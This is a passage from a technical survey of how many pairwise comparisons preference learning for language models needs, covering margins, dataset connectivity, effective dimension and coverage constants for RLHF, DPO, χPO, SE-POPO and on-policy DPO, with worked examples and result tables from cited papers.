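With 4,096 dimensions, going from 60,000 to 40 million comparisons shrinks the power-of-$n$ factor in the second bound by only 0.6%. The bound also contains a factor of $(\log n)^2$, which grows faster than the other factor shrinks, so the guarantee weakens as data accumulate until $n$ reaches about $10^{890}$.

Neither theorem comes with a matching lower bound, but better proofs are unlikely to reduce the required number of comparisons much. A classical result shows that the best possible squared error for estimating a smooth function from direct, noisy observations of its values is of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. The theorem by Sun and colleagues has the same exponent when $\alpha=1$. A comparison is hardly more informative than two noisy scores, so comparisons should not give a much smaller error.

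These rates describe the hardest smooth functions, and the functions networks have to learn may be much easier. Luo and colleagues trained networks to choose between two responses, using 16,384 simulated comparisons with ten inputs. Networks of a wide range of sizes came close to the lowest regret, where regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best response. But the true score depended on the ten inputs only through a single weighted sum of their sines, so the problem was effectively one-dimensional. Whether people's preferences are similarly simple is an empirical question.

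### Larger margins

A developer who only wants the right ranking does not need precise scores. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the score gap is smaller than the true gap, or margin. If the mean squared error on the test pairs is $E$, the error exceeds $t$ on at most a share $E/t^2$ of them, and therefore

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;P(\text{margin}\ge t)-\frac{E}{t^2}.$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with an upper bound in place of $E$. Suppose $E$ is 0.27, as in the linear example, and 80% of pairs have a margin of at least 1. The guaranteed accuracy is only 53%. If all margins were twice as large and $E$ stayed the same, it would be 73%. Doubling the margins helps as much as reducing the squared error to a quarter, which takes four times as many comparisons at the linear rate. (In practice $E$ would rise somewhat, because very one-sided labels reveal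 less about the size of a gap.)

To test this, they took simulated scores for 16 items and spaced them evenly without changing their order, which made the smallest margins much larger. Networks trained on comparisons from the evenly spaced scores were substantially more accurate when there were few comparisons, mostly on pairs whose scores had been close before. The advantage shrank as comparisons were added.

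Margins also affect how quickly the best response emerges. Luo and colleagues assume that the best response rarely wins by a narrow margin. They describe how rarely with a number $a$ between 0 and 1, where higher values mean clearer preferences, and bound the regret by a constant times the squared error to the power $1/(3-2a)$. Without this assumption the power is $1/3$, so clear preferences appear to make a large difference to the bound.

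Part of that difference arises because the bound in their theorem is loose. If a model picks the wrong response, its errors on that response and on the best one must add up to at least the true gap between them. The regret is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times the root of the squared error. This gives a power of $1/2$ without any assumption about margins, and their theorem improves on it only when $a$ is above $1/2$. A standard argument from classification theory gives $1/(2-a)$, which is better throughout. With that power, if the squared error falls like $1/n$, halving the regret takes four times the data without a margin and close to twice the data when the margin is very clear.

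For a finite set of prompts and responses with a linear score, the improvement is larger. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) presents a method whose regret is at most $e^{-n/(cH)}$, with a constant $c$, once $n$ is large enough, and proves that no method can improve on the order of the exponent. The hardness $H$ depends on the most difficult choice and grows with the inverse square of its margin, the difference in score between the best and second-best answers to a prompt. If that margin is 0.01 instead of 1, $H$ can be 10,000 times as large. Language models can produce many near-copies of any good answer, so the smallest margin must be tiny, and the sample size at which the exponential rate begins may be far beyond any dataset. The exponential rate requires the model to get even these choices right, although a developer would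 not mind the second-best answer.

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) studies samples from simple distributions such as Gaussians, with each sample labelled good or bad. In the extreme case where the labels contain no noise, the error in the estimated parameters can fall almost like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, but only if the estimator treats every label as a hard constraint. With noisy labels, the rate is $1/\sqrt n$ again. An AI judge that always gives the same verdict removes the noise, but the estimator then has to fit the judge's mistakes too, and the constraints are useful only if some model in the class can satisfy all of them.

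Developers can choose which pairs to compare, even though they can't make people's preferences clearer. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts, whose scores tend to differ more. In one of their examples, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly, and this rises to 84% if the scores have ten times the variance. The larger gaps are less useful than they appear, because part of each gap reflects that one prompt is easier to answer well than the other, which does not help to choose between two answers to the same prompt.

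### Connectivity

The linear and sparse rates limit the error only on pairs in the dataset. To extend them to other pairs, Pukdee and colleagues define the connectivity of a dataset. Let $\Delta_f$ be the score gap that a scoring function $f$ assigns to a pair. Then the connectivity is

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}[f-g]},$$

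where $\mathcal H$ is the class of scoring functions the model can learn, and the variance is over test responses to the same prompt. The numerator measures how much two functions disagree on the compared pairs, and the denominator how much they disagree on the test responses. If two functions agree on every compared pair but not on the test responses, $\lambda$ is zero and the data cannot tell them apart. Otherwise, the squared error on test pairs is at most $2/\lambda$ times the squared error on compared pairs.

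For unrelated items, $\lambda$ depends only on which pairs annotators compare and how often. The table gives $\lambda$ for four ways of comparing 16 responses to one prompt, with labels divided equally among the chosen pairs. The last column gives the number of labels each way needs, relative to comparing all pairs, to reach the same average error when the scores are close together.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Connectivity $\lambda$ | Labels needed |
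|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 120 | 2.13 | 1 |
| One response with each of the others | 15 | 1.07 | 1.9 |
| Each response with the next in a chain | 15 | 0.041 | 5.7 |
| Eight separate pairs | 8 | 0 | Impossible |

The chain has about a fiftieth of the connectivity of the full design but needs only 5.7 times as many labels. This is because $\lambda$ describes the worst case, which for the chain is an error that builds up steadily from one end to the other, and most errors do not build up like this.

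For a linear score, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how much the features vary in the data with how much they vary among test responses. Chen and Tan prove that if the feature difference between two responses is not a linear combination of feature differences in the dataset, no method can be sure to find the better one, even with infinitely many labels. Covering all directions of a 4,096-dimensional feature space therefore takes at least 4,096 different pairs. Real datasets can meet this requirement, which is the linear counterpart of the $m-1$ comparisons needed for unrelated items.

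The general bound by Pukdee and colleagues also covers neural networks. It limits the squared error on test pairs to order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\hat{\mathcal R}_n+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the score gaps. Because this bound usually falls only like $1/\sqrt n$, halving the connectivity takes four times as many comparisons to make up for it, instead of twice as many at the linear rate.

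The simulations varied connectivity by changing the rejected responses. Connectivity and accuracy were both low when nearly all of these responses were very bad or nearly all were very good. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure. Choosing the rejected responses to maximize connectivity helped only when margins were large. When margins were small, the networks could not rank the items well either way.

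They also measured connectivity on real data. They trained linear scores on the frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They then tested all the scores on UltraFeedback, with new labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
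| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity have the lowest accuracy, despite large margins. Both emphasize safety, while the test set consists of general requests. Four datasets are not much evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback may have the highest accuracy only because its training pairs most resemble the test pairs. Connectivity looks promising as a diagnostic for comparing datasets, but it is hard to use in a guarantee because dividing by these values makes the bound between 660 and 12,000 times as large.

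### How many directions preferences vary in

By the rule of 100 comparisons per feature, 10,000 comparisons are enough for about 100 independent directions, 100,000 for 1,000, and 40 million for 400,000. Whether the linear theory is useful at realistic scale therefore depends on the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the learned score varies.

There are reasons to expect the dimension to be small. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface, though they don't measure its dimension. Annotators may also respond mostly to a few dozen qualities, such as correctness, tone and length. But the dimension has to be counted in the model's features, and a quality that is simple for people, such as correctness, may be spread over many of them.

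Yao and colleagues trained linear scores with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the 2,048 frozen features of Llama-3.2-1B. With 800 comparisons from rm-static, a dataset with human labels, the trained model used 4.5% of the features (about 92), and with 3,200 it used 7.5% (about 154). On the Stanford Human Preferences set, the figures were 4.2% and 7.2%. The penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%, so the discarded features were mostly adding noise at these sample sizes.

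The growth from 92 to 154 makes it hard to treat these numbers as the effective dimension. Some of the growth is automatic, because the researchers weakened the penalty as the data increased. But more data may also reveal features whose effects were too small to detect before. If the number kept growing at the same pace, it would reach about 450 at 60,000 comparisons. The sparse rate would then be about a third of the linear one, a much smaller gain than in the example with 50 features. Two sample sizes are too few to tell whether the growth continues. The count also depends on the coordinates, since a score that varies in a single direction can still put weight on all 2,048 features.

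Good accuracy from few comparisons is compatible with a small effective dimension but hardly requires one. In the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10,000 comparisons for 4,096 features gave accuracies of 74% to 82%. Even if all 4,096 features mattered equally and varied independently, a very crude method, which adds up the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses and uses the sums as weights, would rank 78% of new pairs correctly with error-free labels and 68% with a quarter of the labels wrong.

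People also commonly cite the success of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Its success shows that useful changes to a model can have a simple form. But a rank of 8 in a single $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ weight matrix means 65,536 trainable numbers, and developers usually adapt many matrices at once. If each number counted as a dimension, 60,000 comparisons would not be enough for even one matrix. Low-rank training must therefore use far fewer effective directions than it has parameters, or work for reasons the linear theory does not cover.

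The theory has a larger gap when the features are learned. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features for simplicity and note that InstructGPT's developers trained them along with the reward. The theorem by Sun and colleagues also assumes a known embedding. If training can choose among $M$ sets of features, a standard argument adds about $\log M$ to $d$. Fine-tuning a million parameters stored with 16 bits each allows up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ choices, so $\log M$ is about 11 million and the bound is useless at 60,000 comparisons. This bound overstates the difficulty because training starts from pretrained features and reaches only a small fraction of these choices, but none of the rates above accounts for that.

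Keeping the features frozen restores the small $d$, but it assumes that people's preferences are linear in the features pretraining has found. If they are not, the score converges to the wrong limit. Fine-tuning the whole model can reduce this misspecification, but it makes the dimension larger and unknown. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model, with the $\ell_1$ penalty on the last layer only, and the penalty then improved accuracy by just 0.9%. One possible reason is that a fully trained model can rearrange its features to suit the task, which leaves fewer useless ones for the penalty to remove.

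## How coverage and reward range multiply the data needed

A trained policy may favour responses that are rare in the data, and most of the rates above do not cover such responses. When people almost always prefer one response to another, the size of the score gap is also hard to estimate. In the theory, each of these problems multiplies the number of comparisons needed.

### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

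Suppose the responses in a dataset come from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well such data cover a policy $\pi$ by the average ratio

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This coverage constant is 1 for the reference policy and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are rare in the data, so a large constant means poor coverage. If $\pi$ always gives a response that the reference policy gives 0.1% of the time, the constant is 1,000. If $\pi$ makes each token of a 100-token response 7% more likely than the reference policy does, the whole response becomes about 870 times as likely.

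To see why the constant multiplies the data needed, let $e(x,y)$ be the error in the learned score. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

If the squared error on the reference policy's responses falls like $d/n$, the bound for $\pi$ falls like $C^\pi d/n$. When $C^\pi$ is 1,000, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons therefore gives the same bound as 60 comparisons with perfect coverage. The actual loss reaches the bound only if the errors are concentrated on the responses that $\pi$ favours.

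Single-policy coverage means that this constant is small for one target policy, usually the best one, while all-policy coverage means that it is small for every policy in the class. All-policy coverage is unrealistic for language models. A policy that always gives response $y$ has a constant of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so if the class contains such a policy for the rarest 100-token response, the all-policy constant is at least $10^{500}$.

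### DPO and responses missing from the data

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO needs coverage of all policies, while RLHF can work with less. They measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, not the average. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$, so $y_3$ is absent from the dataset. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$, so it stays the same if the policy moves an equal fraction of the probability of each to $y_3$. Collecting more data from the same reference policy would not fix this.

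DPO can fail even if training determines more than the ratio. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ both have a true reward of 0, and the scaled log-ratio for each is slightly below 0. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the error is 0.01, the probability of each response is $e^{-0.1}$ times its probability under the reference policy, and the missing 9.5% goes to $y_3$. If the error is 0.1, $y_3$ gets 63%. The reference policy never gives $y_3$, so in both cases the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity.

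RLHF avoids this failure with the same labels, so the failure comes from DPO rather than the data. In its second step, RLHF computes the penalty on responses that the policy produces, so the penalty would be infinite if the policy gave $y_3$ any probability. Song and colleagues have to assume that the reward model's scores are bounded, since an infinite score for $y_3$ could outweigh the penalty. Developers can bound the scores by clipping them.

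Real language models give every sequence a nonzero probability, which makes the contrast less sharp. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, RLHF can raise the probability of one response relative to another by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, about 500 million. A response with probability $10^{-30}$ under the reference policy remains negligible, but one with probability $10^{-6}$ can become dominant if the reward model scores it far too high. RLHF's guarantee therefore still requires coverage of all policies within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of the reference policy, here 20. This requirement is weaker than covering every policy, but the coverage constant can still be enormous.

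Song and colleagues also propose a repair, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a Kullback-Leibler penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is computed on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no labels. They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, with GPT-4 as the judge. It raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. It also kept both models closer to the reference policy.

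### Chi-squared preference optimization

The Kullback-Leibler penalty averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so it can stay modest even when a policy makes a rare response much more likely. Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself. That average is the coverage constant, so the new penalty discourages policies that the data cover poorly. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under the Kullback-Leibler penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of about $e^{R/\beta}$. With the chi-squared penalty added, the factor is at most about $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

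Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), needs only a small change to the DPO loss. It replaces each $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

and clips the difference between the two responses.

An example shows what the change can prevent. The reference policy gives a decent response with reward 0.5 half the time, and most of its other responses have reward 0. Two further responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the developer doesn't know which is which. The chance that neither appears in the data is about 13.5%, and the fitted reward may then be higher for the wrong one. If it is, with 10,000 comparisons and $\beta$ at 0.05, DPO would give the wrong response 69% of the time, compared with 0.005% for the reference policy.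 χPO with the same $\beta$ gives it about 0.05% of the time and almost always gives the decent response. A $\beta$ of 0.1 would reduce DPO's figure to 1.5%, but Huang and colleagues construct a second case in which DPO does badly with every $\beta$.

For χPO they prove that, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The bound contains the coverage constant of the target policy $\pi^*$ alone. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the learned policy is still guaranteed to be nearly as good as any policy that they cover well. However, the best $\beta$ depends on the target's coverage, which the developer doesn't know. With a $\beta$ chosen without that knowledge, the bound contains $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of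 its square root, and a constant of 1,000 then multiplies the data needed by a million.

This is a large theoretical improvement, but the guarantee is still uninformative for a language model. In the earlier example of a million fine-tuned parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 million. With $R=1$, a coverage constant of 1,000 and a target error of 0.1, the bound requires about $6\times10^{13}$ comparisons, even with the best $\beta$ and ignoring the hidden constant.

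Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR with a model of about one billion parameters. The table shows win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting (the first row), the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or the penalty is very weak. The same $\beta$ also penalizes more strongly in χPO than in DPO, so comparing them at equal $\beta$ favors χPO. The results support the claim that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, but give little reason to expect a better model from a well-tuned run.

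### One-sided preferences

The factor $e^{2R}$ in the bound for χPO comes from the shape of the logistic curve. If a share $p$ of people prefer the better response, the score gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the slope of the curve at that point is $p(1-p)$. A small error in the share therefore becomes an error in the score gap that is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z},$$

where $z$ is the gap. At an even split the factor is 4. At 99% agreement it is about 100, and at 99.9% about 1,000. For large gaps it grows like $e^z$, so the worst case is exponential in the reward range $R$.

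The number of labels needed grows more slowly than the square of this factor because the labels on a one-sided pair also vary less. The share among $n$ labels has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, so the estimated gap has a variance of about $\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$. The table shows how many labels a single pair needs to reduce the typical error in the gap to 0.2. The last column shows how much the reward range multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound for χPO, assuming the range equals the gap and counting only the exponential part.

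| Share preferring the better response | Score gap | Error in gap per unit of error in share | Labels needed | Factor $e^{4R}$ in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 11 | 280 | 6,600 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 101 | 2,500 | 96 million |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,001 | 25,000 | $10^{12}$ |

At 99% agreement, estimating the gap takes about 25 times as many labels as at an even split. No estimator can do much better with labels on that pair alone. The factor of 96 million is far larger, so most of it probably comes from the proof.

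Other recent guarantees for offline training, where the dataset is fixed in advance, have similar factors. A bound in *Beyond RLHF* (2025) multiplies its coverage constant by $e^{4\gamma R}$, where $\gamma R$ sets the scale of the rewards. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) gives a bound that includes the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ and a coverage term. With $R=3$ and a coverage constant of 1,000, guaranteeing a loss below 1 would take more than $7\times10^{10}$ comparisons.

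The flat curve makes it hard to rank two good responses when the data compare them only with a much worse one. Suppose one good response beats a bad one 99% of the time and another beats it 99.5% of the time. Ranking the two good responses correctly with 95% probability takes about 3,200 comparisons with the bad one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better of the two would win 67% of direct comparisons between them, and about 20 of those would be enough. A developer who only needs to rank a good response above a bad one may not care about the flat curve, since that ranking is obvious whether the good one wins 99% or 99.9% of the time.

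### SE-POPO

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this observation in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* to choose which responses to compare. Earlier methods often compared the current policy's responses with those of the reference policy. As the current policy improves, its responses are preferred in nearly all such comparisons, so the labels provide less and less information about how to improve it further. Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, replaces the policy it compares against from time to time.

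1. The current policy writes one response, and a fixed opponent policy writes the other. An annotator compares them, and the developer updates the policy after each comparison.
2. The training objective is the DPO objective plus a bonus for policies that are predicted to beat the opponent. The bonus encourages the policy to try responses whose quality is uncertain.
3. After a set number of comparisons, a mixture of the policies so far becomes the new opponent, and the procedure starts again.

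If the opponent is much worse than the best policy, the best policy beats it almost every time. A policy that learns to win nearly as often must then be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount of reward. After about $R$ replacements, the opponent is good enough that the curve is no longer flat where it matters. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response $y$ is at most one point better than the opponent's response $y'$, then

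$$r(y^*)-r(y)\;\le\;20R\,\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the best response. An error in the preference probability now costs a multiple of $R$ instead of $e^R$.

The resulting number of comparisons is of order $dR^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ for a target error of $\varepsilon$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions in the class. This disproves the conjecture that exponential dependence on the reward range is unavoidable when the learner can choose what to compare. Huang and colleagues had called that dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. The factor $R^7$ is still large, about 43,000 at 99% agreement. It is always below $e^{4R}$, but it drops below $e^{2R}$ only for ranges above about 6.6, and below $e^R$ only above about 21.5.

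The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, which fits poorly with a model where they are a logistic function of the scores. Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general classes, using a different measure of complexity.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with a reward model in place of human annotators. They left out part of the bonus because generating the responses it required was too slow. On new prompts from the training distribution, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for DPO with fresh comparisons in each round. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%. SE-POPO's lead was small on the first test, where the training and test preferences matched. The experiment did not vary the reward range, so it did not test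 the theorem's main claim.

In a separate, more relevant test of the opponent, models trained for three rounds of DPO on pairs from the current policy beat the base model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for models trained on pairs that mixed the current and initial policies. The published average reward for the third round is higher for the mixed pairs, but the two values are probably swapped, because the one listed for the mixed pairs matches the ordinary DPO run in the main results.

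### Offline and on-policy data

Collecting new comparisons during training can also reduce the extra data that poor coverage requires. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares offline training with on-policy DPO. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy writes both responses, an annotator compares them, and the developer fits the next policy to the new batch with the usual DPO loss. The method does not need an exploration bonus.

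Kim and colleagues consider policies of the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, with known features $\phi$, and measure error as the distance between the learned and true weights $\theta$. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that annotators answer according to the true preferences, and that the target policy has this form and lies within a distance $\rho$ of the reference policy. (They write $R$ for $\rho$, but it is not the reward range.) They also require the target's responses to vary in every feature direction.

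The coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which every weighted sum of features varies at most $C$ times as much under the target policy as under the policy that generated the data. It never exceeds the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and can be much smaller. $C(r)$ is the largest such constant among policies within a distance $r$ of the target. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$.

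Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for offline data, using a reference policy that rarely gives some responses and a set of nearly uniform target policies. No estimator can guarantee an expected error below the order of $\sqrt{C(\rho)/n}$ from $n$ pairs sampled from this reference policy. Guaranteeing an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least about $C(\rho)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. This limit applies to every offline method, including RLHF and χPO, but only in the worst case over reference and target policies.

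On-policy DPO can do better than this limit because its data improve from round to round. Suppose the squared error after each round is $C(r)/n$, where $C(r)$ is the coverage constant, $r$ is the error before the round and $n$ is the number of comparisons in the round, ignoring all other factors. Let $C(r)=e^r$, starting at 1,000. A first batch of 1,000 comparisons reduces the error to 1. The coverage constant is then only 2.7, so a second batch of 1,000 reduces the error to about 0.05. Offline, the constant stays at 1,000, and the same 2,000 comparisons leave an error of 0.7.

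With the coverage constant at 1,000, a target error of 0.1 and constants ignored, the offline limit is 100,000 comparisons. The introduction of the paper gives a short formula for on-policy DPO, $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which comes to about 2,300. The full result is

$$\max\left(\frac{\rho^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(\rho)\log\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

up to further logarithms. If $C(\rho)=e^\rho$, this gives about 4,800, still 21 times fewer than offline.

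The short formula becomes misleading for smaller errors. At a target error of 0.01, it gives 4,600 comparisons, while the full formula gives 480,000. The offline limit is 10 million, still 21 times the full formula's figure. With on-policy data, the coverage constant doesn't multiply $1/\varepsilon^2$, but small errors still require many comparisons because the labels are noisy.

The proven constants are much larger than these examples suggest. For an ordinary Euclidean distance and bounded rewards, the condition on the batch size contains a factor of at least about $2{,}800\,d^2$. With only ten features ($d = 10$) and a coverage constant of 1,000, each round would need about 280 million comparisons, before counting logarithmic factors. The separation between offline and on-policy training is proven, but the theorem doesn't guarantee good results at 2,300 comparisons.

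Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model to label new pairs in each of five rounds. Win rate and reward both rose quickly, while offline DPO, trained for five passes over the first round's data, peaked after the first pass and then got worse. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%.

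These runs had the same amount of training but different numbers of labels, because every on-policy round added new ones. Some of the gain may come from having more comparisons. The experiments show that fresh data are better than repeated passes over old data, which is useful to know when a reward model supplies the labels almost for free. They do not measure how many comparisons each method needs to reach the same quality.

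Developers can also collect human labels in rounds. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of Llama 2 started with 1.5 million existing comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more during training. They describe a typical schedule in which crowdworkers compare responses from the newest models every week.

### Limits on any method

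Some dependence on coverage remains even with on-policy data. Two earlier results that Kim and colleagues cite show that any learner, online or offline, that starts by sampling from the reference policy can need about as many samples as the coverage constant. If the best response has a probability of 0.1%, 500 pairs will miss it 37% of the time, and the learner cannot find out that it is good. On-policy training also needs these initial samples, but it doesn't need that many again for each gain in precision.

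A developer could get around this limit by choosing responses instead of waiting for the policy to produce them. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough if half of the data come from a fixed design that covers every feature direction. The number of comparisons needed is then of order $d\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, with no coverage constant. But computing the design means solving an optimization problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for language models. Someone would also have to write or find the chosen responses.

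Single-policy coverage is not enough if preferences can form cycles. The natural target is then a policy that no other policy beats, as in Nash learning. Huang and colleagues construct two sets of preferences that a learner cannot tell apart using the dataset. In both cases, the data cover a winning policy well, with a coverage constant of at most 2. Yet every algorithm has an expected error of at least $1/8$ in one of the two cases, regardless of its loss or the number of comparisons. To recognize a winning policy, a learner has to know how that policy does against every rival, including those the data don't cover.

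### Coverage of real language models

The experiments described here report win rates, rewards and distances from the reference policy, but not coverage constants. The distances do give a rough indication, because Jensen's inequality implies that

$$C^\pi\ge e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Song and colleagues measured the divergence for the models they trained on TL;DR. The table shows the smallest coverage constants consistent with their measurements.

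| Policy | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Coverage constant at least |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.4 billion parameters | 44.9 | $3\times10^{19}$ |
| HyPO, 1.4 billion parameters | 27.1 | $6\times10^{11}$ |
| DPO, 2.8 billion parameters | 69.0 | $9\times10^{29}$ |
| HyPO, 2.8 billion parameters | 49.0 | $2\times10^{21}$ |

These summaries are at most 53 tokens long, and longer responses can diverge more. For RLHF, Xiong and colleagues cite a divergence above 25, which implies a constant above $7\times10^{10}$. The example with a constant of 1,000 is therefore very optimistic if coverage means the probability ratio. With a constant of $10^{19}$, even on-policy training would be infeasible in the worst case.

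The constants in the table describe the trained policies, and the best policy might be closer to the reference policy. They also apply only if the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset, which is often not the case. Most importantly, coverage measured in features can be far better than the ratios suggest. A summary that the reference policy almost never produces may still combine qualities that are common in the data, such as accuracy and brevity, and a model can learn to favor these qualities without training on that summary. Song and colleagues give an example with linear features in which DPO correctly raises the probability of the best response even though the dataset doesn't contain it.

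Something like this must happen in practice, since the DPO models in the table still had win rates of 42% to 44%. The feature-level constant is therefore more useful to estimate. A developer could compute it for a reward model's frozen features, using the dataset and samples from the trained policy, but the result would apply only to scores that are linear in those features.

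## When a consistent method needs more data than an inconsistent one

Better coverage reduces random error, but an inconsistent method still converges to the wrong answer. Correcting this requires a different method, and a consistent one may need so much data that the inconsistent method is more accurate at every realistic dataset size.

### Where the two errors cross

Call a prompt with two responses, together with the labels collected for it, an item. Suppose a biased method has a fixed error $B$ that no amount of data removes, plus a random error with variance $V/n$ after $n$ items. A consistent method has no fixed error but needs $k$ times as many items for the same variance. The expected squared errors are

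$$\text{biased: } B^2+\frac{V}{n},\qquad \text{consistent: } \frac{kV}{n},$$

and they are equal at

$$n^*=\frac{(k-1)\,V}{B^2}.$$

Below $n^*$, the biased method is more accurate. The table gives $n^*$ for estimating a single share from yes-or-no labels, where $V$ is at most 0.25.

| Fixed error $B$ | $k=2$ | $k=10$ | $k=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25 | 225 | 12,800 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 900 | 51,100 |
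| 0.01 | 2,500 | 22,500 | 1.3 million |
| 0.002 | 62,500 | 562,500 | 32 million |

If a model has to learn $d$ independent directions, its variance is roughly $d$ times as large, and so is $n^*$.

In principle, a developer can estimate $B$ by training the biased method on $n_1$ and then $n_2$ items and measuring the squared errors $E_1$ and $E_2$. The formulas above give $B^2=(n_2E_2-n_1E_1)/(n_2-n_1)$. But the developer has to measure these errors against the true target. If the target is average reward, accuracy on held-out labels can't replace that measurement, because a model can predict anonymous votes perfectly and still rank responses wrongly by average reward.

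### A loss that uses only unanimous items

The clearest conflict of this kind in alignment arises when annotators want different things. Nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous labels, so Shirali and colleagues consider a much richer dataset, in which one person from each of $K$ equally common types labels every item. Let $h$ be the policy's implied score for $y_2$ minus its implied score for $y_1$, as in DPO. Their loss is $-\log\sigma(Kh)$ if all types choose $y_2$, $-\log\sigma(-Kh)$ if all choose $y_1$, and zero if the types disagree.

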